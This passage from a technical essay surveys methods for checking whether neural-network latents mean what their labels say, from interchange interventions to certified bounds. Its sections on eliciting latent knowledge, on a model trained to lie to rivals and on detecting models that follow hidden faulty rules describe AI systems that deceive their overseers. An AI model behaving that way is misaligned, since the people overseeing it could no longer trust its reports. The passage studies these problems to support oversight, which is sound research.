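With the inputs (1, 1, 0, 1), only the first pair matches. The neurons are (0, 0, 0, 1), so *y* is 1 and the answer is "no". With the inputs (0, 1, 1, 1), only the second pair matches, the neurons are (0, 1, 0, 0), and the answer is again "no". Copying *h*₃ and *h*₄ from the second run into the first changes the neurons to (0, 0, 0, 0) and the answer to "yes". The algorithm also gives "yes", because *B*₁ comes from a matching pair in the first run and *B*₂ from a matching pair in the second.

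The test can also reveal a wrong hypothesis. Suppose someone claimed that *h*₄ alone represented *B*₂. Copying *h*₄ from a run on (1, 1, 1, 0) into a run on (1, 1, 1, 1) doesn't change the network's answer, because *h*₄ is 0 in both runs. Under the algorithm, the answer should change to "no". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

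*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement alone does not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter form of causal abstraction therefore also assigns a separate block of neurons to each variable, with a remaining block for neurons that match none. In trained networks, variables are often spread over shared neurons, so researchers usually transform the activations before swapping them. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two runs, and rotates the result back. It trains only the rotation, not the network's weights, so that the network gives the algorithm's answers after swaps. With such a rotation, researchers found the two-pair algorithm in a trained network where no blocks of neurons had matched the algorithm's variables.

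### The objection that any algorithm fits

Training the transformation on the desired answers creates a risk, because a flexible enough transformation could produce those answers by itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen in the extreme case. If the transformation can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided that:

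1. The possible inputs are countable, as digital images and texts are.
2. Every layer gives different activations for different inputs, so no information is lost.
3. At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Roughly, the proof works because a swap creates a combination of coordinates that no real input produces. An unrestricted transformation can map that combination to any activations, including ones that lead to the algorithm's answer, so it works like a lookup table.

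The team's experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. When the transformation was a neural network, interchange accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights. Linear transformations came close to 100% only on a fully trained model.

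If researchers allow only linear transformations, they may miss variables that the network represents nonlinearly, but if they allow any transformation, a successful test is uninformative. Probes have the same problem, since a large enough probe can learn to compute the label on its own.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute its importance. They argue that every network may implement every algorithm in a minimal sense, but few of those algorithms explain the network's behaviour. An explanation should also predict what happens with new kinds of input. For example, a child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing pairs should also solve it with arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. An artificial transformation that ignores how the network works would probably fail such a test.

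An experiment by Sutter, Minder and colleagues supports this reply. Their neural-network transformation had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. But transformations did well on new examples of a familiar kind, so an ordinary test set would not have exposed the problem. A verifier should therefore hold out whole conditions. In the runway example, one could learn the transformation from clear mornings at one airport and test it on cloudy afternoons at another.

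### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Restricting the transformation to linear functions does not fully solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear transformation can combine a direction that reflects the input with an unrelated direction that controls the output. This combination, which the paper calls a parasite feature, makes the network appear to use a variable that it does not use.

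In their thought experiment, a language model chooses "is" or "are" correctly, and someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. Nothing later in the model uses this neuron. Its value, *g*, is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman". The model writes "is" when *n*, the value along its existing direction for grammatical number, is negative and "are" when *n* is positive. Both nouns are singular, so "man" gives (*g*, *n*) = (−2, −1) and "woman" gives (2, −1).

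If we copy the position along the direction halfway between *g* and *n* from the run on "woman" into the run on "man", the activations move from (−2, −1) to (0, 1). The model then writes "are", because the position along *n* is now positive. This swap makes it look as if the model used gender to choose the verb, although by construction it never does.

The team also found an apparently real case in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right. A plausible algorithm has a variable for carrying a one. In 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so the model should carry a one and answer 91. Copying in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. The team made such swaps succeed using a rotation plus a linear adjustment of two dimensions. But when they deleted those two dimensions, accuracy on ordinary additions fell only to 98.8%, compared with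 about 99.1% after deleting two random dimensions. This is strong evidence that the model hardly relied on the supposed carry variable, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Mapping the model's output at each point in the two dimensions gave another clue. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, all the normal inputs lay in a region where the output stayed the same, and the swap had to push them out of it.

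After showing that copying an offset latent changes the steering, a verifier should run a second test, such as deleting the latent and checking whether normal steering gets worse. The first result is not enough because a transformation trained to produce that change may have joined a direction that reflects shadows to one that controls the steering.

### Steering outside the normal range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some published experiments multiply latents by as much as 15. The resulting activations may be unlike any that the model produces on its own. Interchange interventions can have the same problem, even though each value comes from a real input. For example, suppose all normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the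 point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common methods, but they do not consider all of them harmful. A departure does not affect the output if the later layers are insensitive to the direction in which the activations moved. But if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, it undermines claims about how the model normally works, because the output might change as predicted only through that pathway.

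Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured this by planting such pathways in four language models. They built units that activate only when a signal exceeds its highest value on any test prompt, so the units had no effect on normal runs. Switching the units off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

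Rejecting interventions that move the activations too far from normal ones was not an effective safeguard. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying successes that relied on a planted pathway. The activations in those successes were, if anything, closer to normal than in the others. Distributed alignment search also tended to find the planted pathways. When the pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of the method's successes on this task relied mainly on those pathways.

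A better test is to check what happens after the intervention. Liu and Chen limited each later neuron to the range it takes in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This reliably identified interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when single neurons had left their range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

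The problem seems to be rarer in models without planted pathways. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for subject-verb agreement, but only when the team barred the search from the direction the model appeared to use. These figures exclude pathways that the test cannot detect.

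Setting a latent far outside its normal range can show that it is able to affect the output, but not that the model uses this route on ordinary inputs or that the effect shrinks in proportion at normal values. For example, a sharp turn when the offset latent is set to 50 metres is weak evidence of how the aircraft responds to 3 metres. A verifier should instead move the latent between values it normally takes, and compare the size of the steering change with the one that a real change in offset produces. The selectivity scores that Mueller and colleagues obtained at five times the normal maximum show that a latent can affect several concepts, but these side effects might be smaller in ordinary use.

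## Where ground-truth labels come from and where they fail

The tests described so far, whether they read a latent or change it, all assume the labels are correct. The argument's sixth premise is that the labels are correct and stay correct in the conditions where the network will operate.

Wrong labels do more harm when the model has learned the same errors. Suppose 5% of the labels for a yes-or-no concept are wrong. A latent that is always right matches 95% of the labels, while one that has learned the labeller's mistakes as well as the correct labels matches 100%, so the check ranks the less accurate latent higher.

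### Simulators and image generators

A flight simulator gives exact labels, but only for what its programmers built into it. Its runways may lack features of real runways, such as standing water or worn paint.

Labels for real recordings come from instruments, and the usual scores may not reveal an instrument's errors. If the positioning antenna sits half a metre to one side of the camera and nobody corrects for it, every offset label is wrong by half a metre. A constant shift doesn't affect correlation, so MCC would not change. The conversion from latents to metres would reproduce the error, because the verifier fitted it to the same labels. Labels can also go out of date. If an airport repaints its centreline a metre to the left, the old survey gives the wrong offset for every later recording.

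Image generators resemble simulators, but their labels come from the request, which the image may not match. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, asked one for a blue jay with a yellow crown and got an ordinary blue jay. Such generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. To get the yellow crown, the team generated two pictures from the same noise, one of the blue jay and one of a bird with a yellow crown, and averaged the steps wherever they were similar. They relaxed the averaging towards the end and kept only the blue jay picture.

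Most of the generated images were unusable. The team made 500 images for each of 1,485 pairings of a species with an attribute. They used a second AI model to check for the attribute and kept at most the 50 images per pairing with the highest confidence scores. People then inspected samples and discarded unreliable attributes and pairings. About 5% of the images (38,400) remained, with a label accuracy of 98.9% based on the human check.

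### What people disagree about

SUB builds on a collection of 11,788 hand-labelled bird photographs that most research on concept bottleneck models also uses. Bader and colleagues compared the labels on single photographs with the majority vote for each species. When a species had an attribute by majority vote, only 57.5% of the labels on its photographs matched. Some of the mismatches are not errors, since a bird that faces the camera hides its back.

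Researchers usually remove such disagreements between annotators by training on the majority vote for each species, so every bird of a species gets the same labels. On test photographs, one concept bottleneck model matched these species labels 96.7% of the time, while the people who had labelled the photographs matched them only 82.5% of the time. The model probably scored higher by recognising the species and inferring the attributes from it, which is possible because the labels don't vary within a species.

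### Labels from other AI models

Expert labels are expensive, so many recent concept models are trained on labels from another AI model. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from three such AI annotators with reference labels on three image datasets. CLIP scores how well an image fits a phrase, Grounding DINO looks for the region that a phrase describes, and LLaVA-Phi3 answers questions about the image. The table gives precision (the share of an annotator's positive labels that were correct), followed by recall (the share of actual positives that it found).

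| Annotator | Rendered objects | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

The worst results came from the easiest concepts, the colours and shapes of simple rendered objects. Debole and colleagues suspect that the annotators had seen few such images. All three annotator models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. But it would be hard to predict from an annotator's results on birds that it would fail on coloured blocks.

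The team then trained concept models on these labels, using the reference list of concepts for every model. The next table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with one trained on CLIP's scores. AUC is the chance that a latent's value is higher for a randomly chosen image with the concept than for one without it.

| Images | Source of labels | Answers (F1) | Concepts (AUC) | *D* score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
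| Rendered objects | Reference | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Rendered objects | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Celebrity faces | Reference | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Celebrity faces | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Birds | Reference | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

With CLIP's labels, the concepts were far worse even though the answers were about as good. Guessing should give an AUC of 0.5, so the absolute values are hard to interpret, but the gap is too large to doubt. Better labels gave better concepts. A model trained on Grounding DINO's bird labels reached an AUC of 0.79 and a *D* score of 0.60.

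Only the reference labels revealed the problem. Comparing the latents with CLIP's own scores would probably have shown a good match, because the model had learned to imitate those scores. An AI annotator can still label most of the images if experts label a random sample to check its accuracy. If 90% of the annotator's labels are right in a sample of 300, the verifier knows its accuracy to within about 3.4 percentage points. The sample has to come from the conditions in which the network will be used.

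### Ten billion combinations

Even perfect labels cover only the inputs that someone labelled. Ten factors with ten values each have ten billion combinations, so a million labelled images can include at most 0.01% of them.

Whether this matters depends on how many factors interact. If a latent is wrong only when two factors take particular values, there are 4,500 pairs of values to cover. A thousand images, with every factor drawn evenly and independently, would miss fewer than one pair on average. With three factors there are 120,000 combinations, and the same thousand images would miss about 44,000. Recordings are also much less even. If low sun and a wet runway each occur in 1% of images, independently of each other, a set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no image with both.

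These gaps would not matter if the encoder were perfectly modular, because the offset latent would respond only to the offset. But the verifier cannot assume modularity, because the check is supposed to establish it.

SUB shows how badly a match on familiar combinations can mislead. It covers 33 bird species and 32 attributes, and gives each bird one attribute its species doesn't have. The table shows how often models trained on the original photographs detected the new attribute, how often they correctly stopped reporting the old one, and how well they did on the same attributes in ordinary test photographs. All figures are percentages.

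| Predictor | New attribute detected | Old attribute dropped | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, encoder and head trained separately | 40.8 | 51.6 | 95.9 |
| Concept bottleneck, trained together | 34.3 | 54.0 | 96.1 |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7 | 87.2 | 77.9 |
| A separate network for each concept | 0.4 | 100.0 | 78.3 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 79.4 |

The first model matched 95.9% of the labels on ordinary photographs but still reported the old attribute on nearly half of the altered birds. The first two columns need to be read together because a model that always answers "no" scores 0 in the first and 100 in the second, and the separate networks scored almost exactly that. Training on the labels of individual photographs did not help. With those labels, the ordinary designs detected the new attribute in 32.8% and 27.1% of images.

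The use of artificial images might explain part of the drop, but probably not most of it, because Bader and colleagues chose only species that an existing bird classifier always recognised in generated images. Large models that link images and text did somewhat better on a harder task, picking the attribute from a list. They chose the new attribute 39–47% of the time, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people.

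Few verifiers can generate a set like SUB for their own problem. Valentin proposes a test that needs no new images:

1. Train the model on a random 80% of the data and measure its performance on the rest.
2. Pick one labelled image and two of its factors at random, for example an offset of 6 metres and an angle of −10 degrees.
3. Remove every image that is close to these values in both factors, and train a new model on what remains.
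4. Test the new model on the removed images. Its performance should be at least 90% of the first model's.
5. Repeat with 20 random choices.

If "close" means within 1 metre and 2 degrees, and positions are evenly spread, each round removes only about 1.3% of the images. The remaining training images still include aircraft at 6 metres and aircraft at −10 degrees, but none at both. Valentin's version scores the final estimates, but a verifier could score each latent in the same way.

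The test leaves out only pairs of values, so it would miss an error that appears only when three factors combine. It also evaluates the training procedure rather than the network that will fly, because each round trains a new network.

A companion test withholds single values. The verifier removes the largest and smallest 10% of offsets, leaving about −8 to 8 metres, and trains a new model on the remaining images. The verifier then runs the model on the removed images. To pass, at most 2% of their latents can fall in the range that covers 98% of the training images' latents. If more do, the network has mapped positions outside the training range onto positions inside it, and an aircraft near the runway's edge would look safely inside the runway.

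### Who chooses the concepts

A concept can be checked only after someone has decided to label it. Concept models conventionally use 112 of the bird collection's 312 attributes. Those 112 include only 17 of SUB's 32 attributes, so the benchmark could not test those models on the other 15. More than one list of what to label can be correct, as in the circuit with interchangeable quantities, but a list can also be plainly inadequate.

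Some researchers get the list of concepts by asking a language model which ones would help identify each class. Debole and colleagues note that such lists can include concepts that are irrelevant or impossible to see, and can run to ten thousand entries. Longer lists tend to improve accuracy, which they suspect is because more latents carry more information, whatever their names mean, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a list is right.

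Labels should be as detailed as the decision requires. "Left of the centreline", for example, was too coarse for choosing how sharply to steer. A verifier can test whether labels are too coarse by predicting the answers from the true labels alone, as Alshami and colleagues did with coarse parts of objects. If the predictions are poor, no model can get good answers from those concepts without encoding extra information in them.

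The vocabulary also includes the values a label can take. Researchers who look for representations of truth in language models usually label statements as true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that this provides no label for statements about things absent from the training data, or for contested and underspecified claims. It also distinguishes what is true from what the model knows. A latent could accurately encode what a model treats as true and still disagree with the labels wherever the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

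Conversely, a model may have a concept that people lack. In the mild case, people can translate it into their own terms. For example, a model might record what is at every point in a room, and "the diamond is in the room" is then a simple function of those records. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, also imagine a model that predicts society from unfamiliar principles that never mention what any individual wants. They worry most about a mismatch so messy that people would not recognise the model's units as concepts at all. No label exists for such a latent, but a verifier can still measure how much the output depends on it, and could refuse to approve a model that depends on it heavily.

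### Labellers who can be fooled

Christiano and colleagues use a burglar alarm to describe the hardest case. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by predicting what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake. To predict the video correctly, the system presumably has to represent the swap internally, but the people watching see a diamond. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting the system to report what it knows in such cases. ("Latent" here means unreported, and does not refer to the internal numbers.)

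The natural approach is to train part of the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?", using people's answers as labels. This could produce two quite different latents.

| What happens | Label | Latent that tracks the diamond | Latent that tracks people's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Present | Present | Present |
| Clumsy theft | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Theft with a convincing fake | Present | Gone | Present |

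If the labelled set contains only cases that people understand, it omits the last row, and the two latents match the labels equally well. Adding the last row makes the check worse, because the check then marks the truthful latent as wrong. The paper uses "direct translator" for a system that reports its own knowledge and "human simulator" for one that reports what people would believe.

The three researchers consider a series of remedies and look for a counterexample to each. A counterexample only has to be possible, because the researchers want a method that succeeds however the model works internally.

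| Remedy | Reason for hope | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever staged the theft supplies the label | That person knows what observers missed | The latent tracks what the best-informed person could work out |
| AI assistants teach the labellers more | Labels become right in more cases | Training finds knowledge faster than people can learn it |
| Prefer simple answering methods | Imitating a person seems complicated | Translating a very large model is more complicated still |
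| Prefer fast answering methods | Imitating a person takes computation | Human reasoning about the training cases is cheap to imitate |
| Compare answers across many inputs | False beliefs may not fit together | The system learns to look consistent to people |

None of the remedies works in the worst case, although Christiano gave about even odds that a worst-case solution exists. The first remedy is still useful in practice. A verifier can stage some deceptions and label them using knowledge that the observers lack. In the runway example, the verifier would take the offset from positioning instruments rather than from a person who sees the same image as the network. This remedy covers only the kinds of deception that the verifier thinks of.

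In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the problem with theorems about systems that perform optimally however conditions change. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the system can learn their pattern, every such system gives the evaluator's answers. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a system that gives the evaluator's answers may still result, provided training doesn't favor some systems over others that perform equally well. The theorem doesn't give a probability for this. Both results assume that people and the system use the same variables, so they don't address the problem of missing concepts.

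The theorems concern training that judges a system by its behaviour. Probing the system's internals is an alternative, but a probe also has to learn from labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how those labels can be ambiguous, using a game in which a language model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell the bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either.

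Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. In the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, so it ranked nearly every pair of true and false cases backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. Someone who saw only the first score could have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth, although the truth was still easy to read from the activations.

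The second probe had about twice as many examples and needed correct labels for conversations in which the model lied. Nobody has those labels in the vault. The bit also appears in the game's prompt, so the probe may have read a stored copy rather than something the model had worked out.

There is some evidence that truth and other people's beliefs occupy different directions in language models. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe for false statements that people of a past era believed was nearly at right angles to a probe for truth. The paper cautions that truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is. A verifier can use the separation only if their labels distinguish what is true from what other people believe.

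### Working without trustworthy labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that labels found without human supervision can train a model at least as well as human labels. The method searches for true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. However, properties other than truth can also produce consistent labels.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of such methods on harder data. One set contained political statements labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning even when prompted for accuracy. They also tried training sets made up almost entirely of correct examples, and questions with no definite answer, where a good method should give an uncertain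 answer. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, including the approach Christiano and colleagues began with, which trains on easy questions in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. Combining methods helped only partly.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes keeping the human feedback but reinterpreting it. In one early experiment, people rewarded a robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If we know they believed the hand had grasped the ball, we can interpret their approval as approval of grasping. Lang and Forré prove that such feedback determines what people value if their beliefs about the available observations span all the combinations of features that can occur. This is another coverage condition. The method also requires a model of what people believe. Nobody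 can specify one exactly, and the paper's proposal to build an approximate one from a large AI model is untested.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) varies the quality of oversight during training and tells the model how good the oversight is. Users then ask the trained model for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. No label can confirm that the model gives that answer, so it might still be imitating the best evaluator it has seen.

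A more modest aim is to detect when a model's internal state looks unlike anything in the trusted examples, without interpreting that state. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly for characters like Alice and to follow a faulty rule for characters like Bob. Their detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names.

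The best detector that could also use unlabelled test data had an average AUC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, where it performed close to chance on some tasks. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think that such methods may already be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them. The faulty rules were also simple, and none of the models was actively concealing its behaviour.

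## From checked latents to guarantees about behaviour

Once an encoder's latents have passed tests against trustworthy labels, a verifier can try to prove how the rest of the network behaves over a range of latent values, not just on individual samples. Such a proof needs a *specification*, which states precisely what the model must do over a given range of conditions.

### Requirements that are hard to state in pixels

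Suppose a network detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces, and its answer must be correct for any head angle from −30 to 30 degrees. Most proofs about image networks cover small changes to pixel values. Turning a head by even 5 degrees moves the outline of the face, so many pixels change from skin to background. A limit on pixel changes wide enough to allow this would also allow countless images that are not faces, and no network could be right about all of them. If a latent *z* gives the head angle in degrees, the required range can be written as −30 ≤ *z* ≤ 30.

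Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, built a method called AuditAI on this idea. It works as follows:

1. Train a generative model, which can produce images from latents, and find the latents that control properties such as head pose.
2. Train the classifier on the same latents, so that it and the generative model share an encoder.
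3. Take a labelled image, compute its latents, and let the chosen latent vary by up to ε either way while the others stay fixed.
4. Pass this range through the classifier's remaining layers, calculating the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take.
5. Compare the scores at the end. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no value in the range can change the answer. This calculation is the certificate.

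Without the shared encoder, the range would have to pass through the generative model, the pixels and the entire classifier, which would make the bounds much looser. Training also penalises bad worst-case scores, which makes the classifier easier to certify.

### An interval example

The simplest way to do the fourth step is with *interval bounds*. If a layer's inputs lie between *l* and *u*, let *m* = (*l* + *u*)/2 be their midpoints and *r* = (*u* − *l*)/2 the distances from midpoint to edge. For weights *W*, biases *b* and a function *h* that never decreases, such as ReLU, the layer's outputs lie between

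*h*(*Wm* + *b* − |*W*|*r*) and *h*(*Wm* + *b* + |*W*|*r*)

Take a tiny classifier with a head-angle latent *p*, scaled so that 1 means 30 degrees, and an eyeglasses latent *q*, which is 2 for the photograph in question:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*q* + 0.5*p*), *h*₂ = ReLU(*q* − 0.5*p*)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 2.5

The classifier outputs "eyeglasses" if *y* is positive. For angles within 30 degrees, *p* lies between −1 and 1, so each neuron lies between 1.5 and 2.5. Their sum lies between 3 and 5, and *y* lies between 0.5 and 2.5. Since *y* is positive throughout this range, the answer is certified.

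For angles within 60 degrees, each neuron lies between 1 and 3, and the bounds on *y* are −0.5 and 3.5. The certificate therefore fails, although the classifier is right at every angle. The two effects of *p* cancel out, so *y* is always 1.5, but interval bounds assume that both neurons can be at their lowest at once. Splitting the range at zero fixes this. For negative *p*, *h*₁ lies between 1 and 2 and *h*₂ between 2 and 3, so *y* is at least 0.5, and by symmetry the same bound holds for positive *p*. Interval bounds can thus fail to prove a true property, but they cannot prove a false one. With more computation, they can prove some of the true properties they would otherwise miss.

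### What AuditAI certified

Bharadhwaj and colleagues used a tighter variant of these bounds on classifiers with five layers after the encoder. The table shows the *verified error*, the share of test images for which the method could not certify the correct answer.

| Task | Latent that varies | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses on faces | Head pose | 1% | 20% | 48% |
| Eyeglasses on faces | Expression | 1% | 13% | 58% |
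| Vegetation on towers | Clouds | 2% | 14% | 44% |
| Vegetation on towers | Brightness | 1% | 18% | 49% |

Results on chest X-rays were similar. On 100 classes of everyday images from ImageNet, the verified error rose from 20% at the smallest range to 89% at a range four times as wide. The ranges are in latent units, not degrees, so the pose results do not show whether ε = 1 covers a turn of 30 degrees. Converting latent units to degrees would require faces with labelled angles.

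The method tolerated much larger latent changes than certified training on pixels. At a verified error of 50% on ImageNet, the chosen range was 12% of the latent's typical value, compared with 0.14% for the pixel method. At a verified error of 88%, the ranges were 20% and 0.21%. The paper's introduction describes 88% as the verified accuracy, but the results table lists it as the error, which makes the certificates much weaker.

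### Verifying only the end of a larger network

Hanspal and Lomuscio (*Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, 2023) wanted to verify existing networks without rebuilding them around a generative model. They split a trained network into its early layers, which extract features, and its last layers, which produce the answer. They attach a small invertible network after the early layers to turn the features into latents. A verifier can then convert a range of latents back into features and pass these through the last layers. They use a decoder only for training and displaying failures.

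They define three kinds of range. A *segment* joins the latents of two images, such as the same object in two poses. An *axis* varies one latent that training has tied to a labelled attribute or pose. A *region* lets all the latents vary a little at once.

The new design was much faster than the older one, which passes the range through a decoder and then the whole network. On a face classifier with about 72,000 ReLU neurons, the older design with its largest decoder certified none of 100 segments and left 79 undecided. The new design certified 95 or 96, depending on where the network was divided, and took about two seconds or less per segment. It also certified 92 to 96 of 100 pose changes for ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network. Regions were much harder to certify, and fewer than 10% passed even when each latent could vary by only 0.01.

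ResNet18 is large for this field, but the verifier processed only about 500 to 1,500 neuron values. The early layers serve as part of the encoder, and no proof covers them.

When a proof fails, the verifier returns a latent that leads to the wrong answer, which the decoder turns into an image. On faces, only 34% of these images made the full network fail, although a short search nearby found a real failure in every case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recommends examining such images to find out whether the fault lies in the tested network or in the generative model.

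### From single images to whole journeys

The strongest later work has done more to extend what the proofs cover than to handle larger networks. A certificate for a single image does not show that an aircraft stays on the runway, because each steering command changes the next camera image. Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with an image generator to prove that a taxiing network keeps the aircraft on the runway, but the generator's two random inputs have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which lighting conditions a range of them covers. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes these inputs and generates one image for each physical state. This simplifies the proof but leaves out any variation in lighting.

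Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the variation and represent it with physical conditions such as lighting. They train a renderer on simulated images, each recorded with the vehicle's state and these conditions, which serve as the renderer's latents. A range of latents is therefore a range of physical conditions. On taxiing images, a renderer with 50,000 parameters reproduced unseen frames more accurately than the 2.76-million-parameter generator from the earlier work.

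They tested their proof method on a car that has to brake before it hits an obstacle. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to decide each one.

| Images and renderer | Method | Proved safe | Shown unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, older generator | Earlier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, older generator | New | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
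| Colour, new renderer | New | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Nearly all the undecided cells in the last row were ones the team had not yet analysed. Most of the large number of unsafe cells are due to the physical limits of braking. At the benchmark's maximum deceleration of 7.93 m/s², the car could not stop in time from about 32% of the starting conditions, even with full braking from the start.

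The network that estimated distance in the colour test had only 98,000 parameters and used images of 32 by 32 pixels. The benchmark's original network had 1.73 million parameters and was more than twice as accurate. But in 10 GPU-hours the team could verify only 10 cells with it, compared with 120 for the small network. Even GPT-2 is more than 1,000 times the size of the small network. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) reduces the computation by checking a random sample of starting states and using statistics for the rest, while still covering every latent value.

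### What a certificate covers

Every AuditAI certificate guarantees that if the latents lie in a certain set, the remaining layers give a particular answer. To apply a certificate to real photographs, a verifier must also know that every photograph that meets the requirement has latents in that set. The tiny eyeglasses classifier shows how this second condition can fail.

The encoder may misjudge the angle. If it gives a head at 28 degrees a latent that corresponds to 35 degrees, the certificate for 30 degrees does not apply. The proof also does not help if the latent does not represent what its name implies, as with the self-driving car's pedestrian latent.

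A less obvious problem is that other latents can move too. Suppose turning the head also lowers the eyeglasses latent *q* from 2 to 1.2. Then *y* is 2.4 − 2.5 = −0.1, and the classifier misses the eyeglasses. The certificate is still valid, because it covers only cases where *q* stays at 2. A certificate for one latent therefore depends on modularity, which the verifier has to establish separately.

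Proofs that use a renderer cover only the images it can produce, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their renderer to a real camera. AuditAI's proof does not require generating images, but its encoder assigns latents to any input, and the latents of an unfamiliar kind of image can fall inside the certified range by accident. In one test, Bharadhwaj and colleagues changed the brightness of images directly and found that 96 of 1,000 certified images could still be attacked by altering pixels.

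Wide ranges can also include images that would never occur. People asked to tell generated chest X-rays from real ones did little better than guessing for ε up to 1, but were right more than 70% of the time for ε of 4 or more. The team therefore recommends leaving such wide ranges out of the model's documentation.

### Bounding the encoder's error

A guarantee is possible even if the encoder makes errors, as long as they are bounded, though proving the bound is the hard part. If the angle latent is never wrong by more than 4 degrees, a proof for all latents within 34 degrees covers every real head within 30 degrees.

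Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, derive such a bound for a camera that looks at a flat object of known shape, such as a road sign or runway markings. Their renderer has no learned parameters, because they calculate it from the camera's optics and the object's geometry. They train an encoder to recover the camera's position from the rendered images, then test it on a grid of millions of positions. The bound is

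error ≤ (δ + η)(*L*₁*L*₂ + 1) + *E*

where η is the grid spacing and *E* the largest error on the grid. *L*₁ limits how fast the image changes as the camera moves, and *L*₂ how fast the estimate changes with the image. Any position is close to a tested one, so its image and its estimate cannot differ much from the tested ones. δ is the largest distance between two positions that produce the same image.

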